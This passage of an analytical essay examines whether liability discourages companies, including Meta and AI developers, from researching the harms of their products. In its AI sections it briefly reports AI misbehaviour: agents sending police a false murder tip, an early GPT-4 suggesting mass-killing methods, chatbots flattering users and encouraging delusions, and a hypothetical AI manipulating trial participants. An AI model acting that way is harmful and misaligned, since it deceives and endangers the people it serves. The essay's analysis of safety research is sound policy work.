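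The foundation could weaken Meta's reasons for not studying the harm its products may cause. If outside researchers can find harm using Meta's own data, Meta will gain less by not doing the research itself. It would also do better to learn of a problem early, while it still has time to change the product, than to learn of it from a published study.

That depends on the foundation getting useful data. Teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, so a study of volunteers could miss the worst affected. A foundation limited to the data Meta chooses to hand over would be less of a threat than one that can ask for more. Platformer points out that nobody knows yet how much freedom the researchers will have.

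Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta has made the promised changes, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The auditor's recommendations aren't binding, although Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. An auditor who can read internal files also gives employees another reason to be careful about what they write. The reported terms don't require Meta to restart its own research.

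### YouTube, TikTok, Snap and Apple

Nobody has published comparable evidence about other companies. In their filing, the school districts also accuse Google, TikTok and Snap of hiding known risks, but in less detail. Those companies may have done less research than Meta, kept it quieter, or had nobody like Haugen to leak it.

Zuckerberg's email is poor evidence about his rivals because he was guessing, as he acknowledged in Apple's case. YouTube has a committee of independent experts to advise it on young users, and Snap launched an index of young people's digital well-being in 2022, the year the federal proceeding began. Neither company seems to be refusing to investigate, though a company can pay for a general survey of well-being without learning much about the harm its own app does. KGI's comparison of TikTok's internal and public figures showed that TikTok had been collecting relevant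 data too.

Apple is also a weak comparison because it has less of this kind of harm to study. It doesn't run a social network, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out. In its one relevant retreat, Apple announced plans in 2021 to scan users' iCloud photos for child abuse images, then dropped them after privacy advocates objected. No one has shown that lawsuits played a part.

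The email is better evidence of how bad press about one company can lead others to cut their research. Zuckerberg thought Meta's rivals were doing well because they didn't look into the risks of their products, and he considered copying them. A rival watching Meta in 2021 could have drawn the same conclusion without being sued. If research into teenagers' mental health fell at several companies after the leak, we couldn't tell from the timing alone whether they feared lawsuits or bad press.

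### The list of rejected proposals

Meta's records can establish that liability influenced particular decisions, and the four documents come close to doing so. They can't show how often this happens at other companies. Theory predicts a strong chilling effect at a company like Meta, so finding one there is weak evidence of one at other kinds of firms, such as makers of brake cables. Finding no trace of one at Meta would have been more surprising and a bigger problem for the theory.

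Even for Meta, the number of studies it would have done without the lawsuits is unknown. The senators asked for records that could help, including every research application concerning minors under the Social Issues Protocol, the reason for each rejection or change, and the name of whoever made the decision.

A researcher with a longer list covering other topics and earlier years could compare approval rates. Suppose Meta had approved 80% of proposals on teenagers' mental health before October 2022 and 50% afterwards, while approvals on subjects not facing lawsuits fell from 80% to 70%. The lawsuits would then plausibly explain 20 of the 30 percentage points. Leaks and budget cuts could explain the other ten if they affected both groups of topics equally.

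That would probably underestimate the effect, because researchers stop proposing studies they expect the company to reject. If half the team switched from body image to safer topics, the approval rate could recover while the research on body image disappeared. One of the virtual-reality whistleblowers described something like this, saying the company's internal experts could only support "non-sensitive" topics.

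## Count the safety work that liability prompts

George Volichenko's manager at Instagram reportedly said that Meta kept a safety team partly because it expected lawsuits, which is the reverse of a chilling effect. Economists have looked for the same response across whole industries. They had no count of the safety tests that firms run for fear of lawsuits, so they measured research spending, patents and new products.

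### Research budgets and insurance bills

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They used a firm's spending on liability insurance as a proxy for its exposure, and asked whether more exposed firms did more research relative to their size. They estimated that liability costs, at their average level, raised research spending by 15%. By that estimate, a manufacturer that spent $23m a year on research would have spent $20m without liability costs.

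The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes. That makes sense if lawsuits were the cause, because design defects had become more prominent in American liability law. But the effect was positive only at low and moderate liability costs. At very high costs, more liability was associated with less innovation.

Research budgets also pay for work on making products cheaper and faster, so some of the extra money may not have gone to safety. The study also compares different firms, not the same firms before and after a change in the law. A firm with an unusual product may have both a large research budget and a large insurance bill. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), reports that he and Moore found higher liability costs, relative to sales, in industries with rapid technological change. Some of the correlation could therefore exist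 because research raises liability costs, and he accepts that causality is hard to sort out.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary liability severely discourages research. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) concludes that the more extreme claims of this kind "appear to have no basis in fact".

### Safer devices for doctors who fear lawsuits

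Changes in state law give better evidence. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) tracks medical instrument patents from 1985 to 2005, when some American states capped damages for pain and suffering. Patents fell by about 14% under the caps, though they should have risen if liability holds inventors back. Most of the drop came after five years, which is plausible given how long a device takes to develop.

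Patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which the caps shouldn't have affected, didn't fall. The drop in medical patents was large in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, and too small to distinguish from chance in fields such as dentistry.

Galasso and Luo trace the effect to the liability of doctors, who are the device makers' customers. Suppose a monitor costs a self-insured clinic $10,000 a year and cuts its annual chance of a malpractice claim from 4% to 2%. If a claim costs $600,000, the monitor saves the clinic $12,000 a year on average, so the clinic buys it. If a cap brings the cost of a claim down to $400,000, the monitor saves only $8,000 and the clinic does without. The manufacturer then has less reason to develop a better one. (Doctors with insurance have a weaker version of the same incentive, because a claim still costs them time and reputation.)

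The lost patents were of middling quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The caps had no clear effect on the most-cited fifth of patents.

Fewer patents needn't mean more injuries, either. Viscusi cites a study by Rubin and Shepherd, who linked tort reforms, including caps like these, to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They counted deaths from all accidents except those involving motor vehicles, and many of the deaths they counted had nothing to do with a faulty product. The study is weak evidence about product safety, but it is a good reason not to equate patents with lives saved.

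### What anaesthetists learned from old lawsuits

American anaesthetists used lawsuits as a source of data. They paid high malpractice premiums in the early 1980s, and in 1985 their professional society began collecting insurers' files on closed claims. Anaesthetists read each file and recorded what had gone wrong. Together, the files showed a pattern that no single hospital had enough disasters to reveal.

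The largest group of serious injuries involved breathing. Some patients had received too little air, and in others the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The reviewers thought two monitors could have prevented many of these injuries. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the tube is in the right place.

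The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national monitoring standards in 1986 and required pulse oximeters from 1990. Over the following years, deaths and brain damage made up a smaller share of malpractice claims, and inflation-adjusted malpractice premiums fell.

Liability deserves much of the credit for the database, which couldn't have existed without the claims, and some for the urgency. Its contribution to the fall in injuries is harder to judge. A television documentary had frightened the public about anaesthesia in 1982, and pulse oximeters had only recently become practical. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted their own standards in 1985, before the project had published its main results. When the project's researchers later examined claims from 1975 to 2000, they found that the decline in deaths and brain damage didn't seem to result from the spread of the two monitors.

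The project also avoided most of the legal risk that worries manufacturers. The patients had already sued and the cases were over, so a bad finding couldn't make the defendants' position worse. The sealant company has no closed claims to study, because its customers don't know that its product injured them. Insurers of AI agents would also have few past claims to study for now.

### Scanner makers respond to the news

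Firms sometimes do a great deal of safety research even when the law hasn't changed. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles about this and similar accidents.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for controlling radiation with patents for other features of the same kinds of machine. After the scandal, the radiation-safety patents more than doubled relative to the others. Manufacturers also applied to sell more new products with safety features.

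Liability can't easily explain this. *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article in which Galasso and Luo summarise their research, reports that regulators found no violation by the manufacturers and courts cleared them, because hospitals had set up the scanners incorrectly. Galasso and Luo credit the customers, because hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners and manufacturers competed to sell them safer ones.

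Hospitals can be sued too, so some of that demand may have come from their own legal risk, as with the clinic and its monitor. But the study is a strong reason not to assume that lawsuits caused a burst of safety research after a scandal, because the same rise in patents would have looked like a success for liability if the courts had not ruled as they did.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what customers and regulators would have achieved anyway. A firm whose product hurts people loses customers, and regulators may also require it to make the product safer. Polinsky and Shavell think liability often adds little for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because problems with them attract attention. In the studies they found of such products, liability had produced no measurable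 gain in safety.

But liability is expensive. For each dollar that victims of product accidents receive through the liability system, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability is often not worth having for these products, even if juries make no systematic mistakes. They find a stronger case for it when a product has small sales, and a still stronger one when a firm injures strangers, such as neighbours of a chemical plant, who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere.

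This argument weakens the claim that liability makes firms investigate, but only for harms that customers can see. CT makers had competed for decades on speed and image quality, while a technique that could cut radiation doses by up to 80–90% went unused. Customers began to demand it only after the accidents became news. A customer who has never heard that a floor sealant damages lungs can't press its maker to investigate.

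Liability is a weak incentive when customers can't prove what made them ill. It probably prompts the most additional safety work when buyers can't judge a danger in advance but an expert can establish it afterwards, and when the product is too obscure for journalists or regulators to notice. A brake cable made by a small company is a good example.

### DuPont stops selling to implant makers

Until about 1990, DuPont sold plastics to companies that made medical implants, and warned them that they were responsible for testing the implants. Then Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after problems with its implants. Patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and still had money. Makers of silicone faced many similar suits over breast implants.

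DuPont responded by refusing to supply any maker of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In a survey commissioned by the device industry, about 60% of plastics suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. The survey deserves some suspicion because the industry wanted legal relief, but suppliers did refuse to sell.

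Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that after 1990 patents for implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even with jaw and breast implants excluded. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy plastic elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

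This is the clearest evidence that liability can reduce research, but the suppliers left because they had little to gain by staying, not because they were avoiding bad news about their own plastics. Their patents for plastics didn't fall. Suppose a supplier earns $200,000 a year from an implant maker and has a 1% annual chance that the implant fails, its maker goes bankrupt and the supplier faces a $50m lawsuit. The risk costs it $500,000 a year on average. Investigating the implant would require specialist knowledge of somebody else's product to protect a small sale, so the supplier does better to stop selling.

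Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year at least. That figure leaves out any injuries they would have caused.

### When the bill exceeds the profit

A manufacturer can reach the same point with its own product, which may explain why Viscusi and Moore's result reversed at very high costs. For example, a product might earn $5m a year before legal costs, and safety research costing $1m a year would halve its expected legal bill.

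| Expected legal bill | Profit without research | Profit with research | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $4m | $3.5m | Sell it as it is |
| $4m | $1m | $2m | Do the research |
| $9m | A loss of $4m | A loss of $0.5m | Withdraw the product |

The company does the research if it expects to pay between $2m and $8m in liability. If it expects to pay less, the research isn't worth the cost, and if it expects to pay more, it abandons both the product and the research.

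If courts are unpredictable, there may be no level of liability at which the company does the research. Suppose juries give so little weight to a product's safety that the research cuts the expected bill by only a tenth. The research would then be worth its price only if the bill were above $10m, but the company withdraws the product once the bill passes $5m. It therefore never does the research, although it may still be paying millions in damages. Viscusi thinks punitive damages have this defect. By 2008 American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100m, and he sees little connection between their size and any sensible incentive for safety.

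The case of the drug company G. D. Searle resembles the last row of the table. Viscusi writes that Searle spent $1.5m in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive device, the Copper-7. The device had sales of only $11m a year, and Searle stopped selling it.

Executives say such withdrawals are common. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 500 chief executives in 1988. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that opposed the growth of liability, a third of the firms had cancelled new products because of liability risks. Four in ten chief executives said liability had a major impact on their companies, and more than half of those companies had discontinued product lines.

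These figures cover products, not research, and an executive who dislikes lawsuits may blame them for a product that would have failed anyway. The Mackinac Center also claims that firms will avoid research that could hurt them in court, but it offers no numbers for that. One of its examples is Rawlings, which stopped making football helmets in 1988 after spending more than $1m on helmet research over ten years. If liability ended that research, it did so by leading Rawlings to stop making helmets. The company had kept investigating while other manufacturers were losing helmet cases.

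Chief executives may also be the wrong people to ask. For RAND's *Designing Safer Products*, Eads and Reuter instead interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers. Wagner cites their study when she argues that executives can wrongly assume another department has tested for safety. An executive who assumes this can report which products the company cancelled but may not know which tests it skipped.

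### Seven years before the redesign

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation totaling 215,483 cases. In normal years, a company had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in the categories where it was at some point sued. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%.

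The companies kept up their research, however. Their patenting in the affected fields held steady or rose, and the share of those patents related to safety was higher until the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo identified safety-related patents by words in the title or summary, such as "safe", "failure" and "problem". General Motors had told its engineers to avoid the word "problem", yet device makers published more patents containing such words while plaintiffs' lawyers were looking for evidence against them. This is evidence against the idea that a lawsuit scares a company out of all research into danger. But patents describe general solutions and rarely include an admission that a particular product hurt anyone.

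The number of new products recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended, however long it had lasted. If the companies had only needed time to design something safer, some of those in the longest cases should have finished before the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo suggest that they were waiting for it to end, because a plaintiff's lawyer could present a redesign as proof that the old device was defective. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is supposed to remove that fear, but state rules vary and lawyers can use a redesign as evidence for other purposes. People in the industry told the researchers that the worry was real.

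Liability seems to have encouraged these companies to study safety but discouraged them from acting on what they learned. As a result, patients may have kept receiving the older devices for years. The devices introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths, but without sales figures nobody can tell whether each device was safer or doctors were using fewer of them.

### The old sealant and the new one

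Most of this evidence concerns research into making the next product safer. The claim that liability deters investigation is mainly about looking for harm in products already sold, and a company can do less of that while doing more research on new products.

Suppose the sealant company spends $10m a year developing new coatings and $2m following the health of people who used the old one. A rival then loses a large lawsuit. The company raises its development budget to $12m, to find a formula without the suspect ingredient, and cuts the health study to $500,000. Its total research spending rises by 4%, and it will probably file more patents. An economist looking at total spending and patents would conclude that liability encourages research, while Wagner would conclude from the three-quarters cut to the health study that the company was choosing ignorance.

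Both would be right, and the company would be acting sensibly in each case. A safer formula reduces future claims and alerts nobody, while the health study could help past customers prove their claims. That is why testing was so expensive in the calculation that included past harm.

The two kinds of research overlap. A chemist who wants a safer formula has to know what is wrong with the old one, and her notes could be as damaging as the scooter memo. But she can ask a narrower question, such as how much vapour each formula gives off, without investigating whether the old one made anyone ill.

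Galasso and Luo's data on medical devices come closest to covering harm from products already sold. Manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports. Between 1999 and 2019, however, the agency let makers of about 100 types of device send summaries to a second database that it kept from the public. That database received 5.8 million reports. Reports predicted mass litigation only when they were public.

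This supports one step in the chilling argument, because it suggests that information about past injuries leads to lawsuits when plaintiffs' lawyers can see it. The study didn't test the next step, that companies look less hard for injuries when their reports will be public. Galasso and Luo found no sign that companies used the hidden database mainly to conceal serious incidents, and people in the industry said companies used it to save time.

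The hidden database might still allow a test. When a device fails, its maker can examine the returned part and interview the surgeon, or simply file the report. If companies examined more of their failed devices once the reports on them became secret, but no more of their other failed devices, publicity had probably been discouraging them from investigating. Lawsuits would be the most likely reason, though bad press could have the same effect. Patent records can't be used for this test, because companies don't patent the discovery that a product has hurt someone.

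## Judge the claim for AI developers

AI developers can do both kinds of research that the sealant company did. Before releasing a chatbot, they try to provoke dangerous answers from it (called red-teaming) and fix what they can. After the release, they can study whether it has made users lonelier or more likely to hurt themselves. Liability affects the two kinds of research differently, and people who argue about AI and lawsuits often don't say which kind they mean.

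### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The court let her claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death go ahead, according to ARI's *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising but not enough*. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, another teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide. By March 2026 OpenAI, Google and Character.AI faced many consumer-safety and wrongful-death suits, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*.

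The Raine family argues, in part, that OpenAI tested too little. They allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan reports that many later complaints make similar allegations. If juries accept them, skipping tests will cost developers money, as it did the makers of DES.

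Other plaintiffs focus on what developers say about safety. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that the states object to misleading statements, not to a dangerous model. A developer can reduce the risk of such a suit by testing its claims before it makes them, or by making fewer claims.

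The next month, four nonprofits sued five developers to stop them from building advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Developers have published a lot about both dangers, so the case may show how much their own warnings can hurt them in court.

Chatbot injuries fall between the snapped brake cable and the sealant. A family can often read what the chatbot wrote, because the conversation is still in the dead person's account, but they have to prove that it contributed to the death. Suppose the transcript gives them a 40% chance of winning, and an internal study of how the chatbot affects suicidal users would raise that to 50%. Using those figures in the sealant calculation that included past harm, the company's average cost is $20m without testing and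 $22m with it. Testing cost the sealant company ten times as much as not testing. For the chatbot company, the two costs are close enough that a small benefit from a clean result would make the study worthwhile.

A transcript is less useful for slower harms. A teenager who has grown lonely over two years may have thousands of messages from a chatbot, each harmless on its own. Only research on large numbers of users could show whether the chatbot was responsible, so the developer is again in the same position as the sealant company.

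### Avoiding knowledge of what a model says

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley made an early version of the chilling argument about AI. Some kinds of liability for harmful speech apply only to a speaker who knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. They warned that developers might avoid this liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

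One of their examples is defamation. A version of ChatGPT falsely said that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. A public figure who sues over such a statement has to prove that the company knew it was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth. Courts have generally required knowledge about the particular statement, so OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes things up may not be enough. A company that searched its chats for false accusations would gain the knowledge courts look for. If it then trained the model to stop making them, the training could be evidence of what it had known.

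This argument doesn't cover all liability based on fault. Under negligence, Henderson and colleagues expect developers to use a different evasion, adding boilerplate warnings instead of making their models more accurate. They also think work to prevent harm may count as reasonable care. The incentive to avoid knowledge weakens if courts decide that every developer now knows models make false statements, or if they punish wilful blindness (deliberately not confirming what one already believes is probably true).

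They would judge a developer by whether it used standard practices to reduce the risk, regardless of what it knew, and would protect developers that followed the best practices. They reject strict liability for AI speech because they fear it would shut down the industry.

Other writers worry that research developers have already published could be used against them. In one pending case, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT practise law without a licence. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem because it had published research on why models confidently state false things. According to the article, OpenAI's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, is also likely to weaken its defence. OpenAI may want to argue that it merely passes on other people's content, which is hard to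 reconcile with the card's detailed account of how the company shapes the model's answers.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) conclude in *Behind the Curtain* that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". They expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it.

That is a prediction that developers will say less. It supports predicting less research only if the research itself adds to their legal risk. Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have warned about AI so often that one more general study would hardly help a plaintiff prove the danger was foreseeable. But a study of a specific failure, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's delusions, could help a great deal.

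VandeHei and Allen also say the likely defence is that developers spoke frequently about the dangers and took pains to protect users. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's built-in safety features as a measure of how careful the people behind it were, which would make that defence easier to prove.

In the CNBC report *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) raised the same worry about research on users. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in such research and, after the verdicts against Meta, had to consider whether to keep funding it or suppress it.

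### Damages for a near miss

The main case for the opposite effect is *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), by a law professor at the University of Houston. Weil points out that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so regulators can't simply list the right precautions. A developer that must pay for any harm its systems cause has a reason to look for new precautions. Under negligence, he argues, it would only have to adopt well-established ones.

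Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2bn, which is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20m in punitive damages on top of compensation.

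This would work only if near misses were fairly likely to come before a catastrophe, and if the precautions that prevent them also made a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that either condition could fail. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agrees that developers might eliminate the near misses "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He would therefore base the damages mainly on how closely the risk of a near miss is linked to the risk of a catastrophe.

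The proposal also asks jurors to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil says they will know how the system failed and can hear from experts, but the best evidence may be in the developer's own files. If jurors would put the chance at 0.02% without that evidence, the punitive damages fall from $2bn to $200m. A developer that would deploy the system whatever its research found could save $1.8bn by never doing the research. But a developer that would hold the system back after a bad result has good reason to do the research, because it would then avoid paying any damages. A developer that expects jurors to exaggerate the danger also has good reason to do the research.

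No US court currently awards damages on this basis, and Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, criticised the case for liability in 2025, arguing that norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. He also supported a federal ban on state AI rules. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that such a ban could remove state rules without replacing them. Another critic, Geistfeld (2026), argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the standard analysis is biased in favour of strict liability, which many scholars support because AI systems are so opaque that victims could rarely prove negligence or a defect.

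Neither objection is about developers avoiding research, a problem Ramakrishnan raises directly. One of his proposals would reduce that problem, though he proposes it for another reason. If a chatbot clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the family take the case to a jury without proving what the developer did wrong. A judge might go further and require the developer to prove that it had been careful. A developer that had done no research would then have little evidence of care, as under the EU's new directive.

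Ramakrishnan concedes that plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault have less reason to search a company's files, and that such searches have helped expose dangerous products. But this is partly an advantage for a developer deciding whether to start a study, because the results are safer to have when plaintiffs search less. He still thinks the government or neutral experts should check before a release that developers are investigating properly.

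Others would also shift the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute defends its strict liability bill by arguing that victims can't prove negligence when a few developers keep the evidence inside their labs. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes making a developer that keeps its methods secret prove that its model didn't cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its methods with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. This rule would discourage secrecy, but a developer could still register its methods without having studied its users.

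### Charging more for an untested system

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants to require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers charge more when they can't judge a risk, so a developer that hadn't evaluated its systems would pay higher premiums every year, whether or not anyone got hurt. This could answer the argument that liability discourages firms from investigating risks, though Weil doesn't present it that way.

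Suppose an insurer charges $40m a year for a system that passes a thorough evaluation and $120m for one that fails, and 70% of systems pass. The average premium is $64m. If the insurer also charges $64m for an untested system, the developer gains nothing by paying $10m for an evaluation. If the insurer instead charges $84m for an untested system because it can't judge the risk, the evaluation saves the developer an average of $10m after paying for the evaluation. That saving must cover any added legal risk, since plaintiffs may obtain whatever the developer gives its insurer.

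Weil prefers insurers to private auditors because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and he expects developers to choose lenient ones. He compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies that approved bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. California's SB 813 would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting an approved private organisation's standards, but it failed in 2026.

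Weil objects that such protection encourages developers to do only what qualifies them for it. The same objection applies to Henderson and colleagues' proposal. If the approved practices address false accusations but not risks to lonely teenagers, a developer can qualify without studying those risks.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say insurance probably won't make developers pay for the harm they do unless the law first makes them liable for it. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so premiums won't reflect them. Weil's partial answer is that many precautions, such as stronger containment during tests, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophic risk. For the largest losses, he suggests making all developers share the cost, as US nuclear operators do.

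Insurers also need to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, which they may not be ready to do. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, so insurers charge nothing extra for it.

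Trout and colleagues recommend setting premiums partly by how well a system performs in evaluations, which would give companies a direct reason to test. Some of them work for insurers that could sell such policies, and others for OpenAI and Anthropic. They think coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030. Until such coverage exists, insurance can't explain much of what developers do.

### What developers have published

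OpenAI was publishing research on its models' dangers before any of these lawsuits. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4, which Henderson and colleagues cite, described how early versions of the model would suggest ways to kill as many people as possible with $1.

OpenAI also kept publishing data on its product's risks after the Raine family sued. In October 2025, two months after the complaint, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Releasing these figures shows that OpenAI was not suppressing everything a plaintiff might quote.

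But the figures show only how many distressed people use ChatGPT, while the lawsuits depend on whether ChatGPT makes them worse. OpenAI also reported that its latest model responded properly in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The announcement could help OpenAI in court by showing that it had looked for a problem and reduced it, although a plaintiff could point to the 23% of test conversations the older model handled badly.

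Research on how chatbots affect people is a better test of whether lawsuits deter a developer. In March 2025, before the Raine suit, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with almost 1,000 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, though the experiment couldn't show that heavy use was the cause. If OpenAI published a stronger study of whether heavy use causes loneliness while families were suing it, that would be good evidence that lawsuits don't deter such research.

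In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. OpenAI said it had expanded the team's scope. A worker who loses her job to AI generally has no claim against the developer, so if the report is right, fear of injury suits doesn't explain the reluctance. Concern about publicity or politics is more likely. An outsider who saw similar reluctance to publish research on teenagers might easily have blamed lawsuits.

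Anthropic has published embarrassing findings too. In October 2026 it disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Anthropic apparently found these incidents by searching its old logs, much as the EPA's amnesty tried to get chemical companies to search their old studies.

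That search is evidence against a strong chilling effect, but admitting the incidents carried little legal risk. Nobody processed the visa applications and the police treated the tip as spam, so few people had grounds to sue. The authorities also heard about the incidents only months after they happened. The White House then ordered leading developers to disclose any similar incidents they knew of. Like other duties to report only what a company knows, the order gives developers no reason to start searching.

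Google and xAI have sometimes published safety reports after releasing the models they cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its report in August. Haste explains these delays at least as well as lawsuits do. OpenAI faced more suits over users' deaths than xAI did, but it usually published its reports on launch day.

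Character.AI and Meta responded mainly by changing who could use their products. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. Removing teenagers reduces future claims without any need to study the products' risks. Kahn reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Whatever the reason for the filing, a bankrupt company gains little from research that would lower its future damages.

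### Letting evaluators in

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. As Neely explains, METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

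A developer that wanted to stay ignorant of its models' dangers would be unlikely to do this, because plaintiffs can read a critical report too. But the terms let Anthropic avoid some subjects. It decides what falls into the redaction categories, and an agreed scope can leave out whole areas of research. METR mainly studies what models can do without supervision, rather than how they affect the people who talk to them.

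Ramakrishnan gives another reason for caution. Evaluators who rely on developers for access have a strong incentive not to upset them, and former employees of the leading developers founded many of the evaluation organisations. He worried partly that evaluators might be unwilling to testify for injured people, and working inside a developer's offices could make them more reluctant.

### Testing models and studying users

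Developers are open mostly about how their models behave. Kate Blocker, of the nonprofit Children and Screens, sees "a significant gap in research regarding the impact of chatbots" on child development, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. Eberly, in *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, reports that researchers are similarly concerned that developers focus more on technical questions than on effects on people.

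This is the pattern that the economic theory predicts.

| | Testing a model before release | Studying harm to its users |
|---|---|---|
| Who else could find the problem | Anyone who can use the released model | Mostly the developer, which holds the conversations |
| Who could sue after a bad result | Few people, unless older models share the fault | Anyone the product has already harmed |
| Likely remedy | Retrain the model or delay its release | Change or withdraw a product that people like |
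| Commercial value | Helps to sell the model to businesses | Small, and a bad result could drive users away |

The first row matters most. Outsiders can test a released model by typing questions into it. A Stanford team led by Myra Cheng found that chatbots from several companies tend to flatter their users. If a developer skips such a test, someone else will probably publish the result. But outsiders would have to recruit teenage users and follow them to learn whether two years of flattery harms them, while the developer already has their conversations.

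The second row is less clear-cut than it looks because developers release new models every few months, and each resembles the last. If a test shows that a new model encourages delusions, it may also be evidence that the old one did, and millions of people have already used that model.

The gap that Blocker describes has other plausible causes, and some gap would exist even if nobody could sue. A red team can test a model in days, but a study of child development takes years, and by then the model is obsolete. Research on children also needs parents' consent, and research on users takes psychologists, whereas the engineers who build a model can often test it themselves.

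### Other reasons for openness

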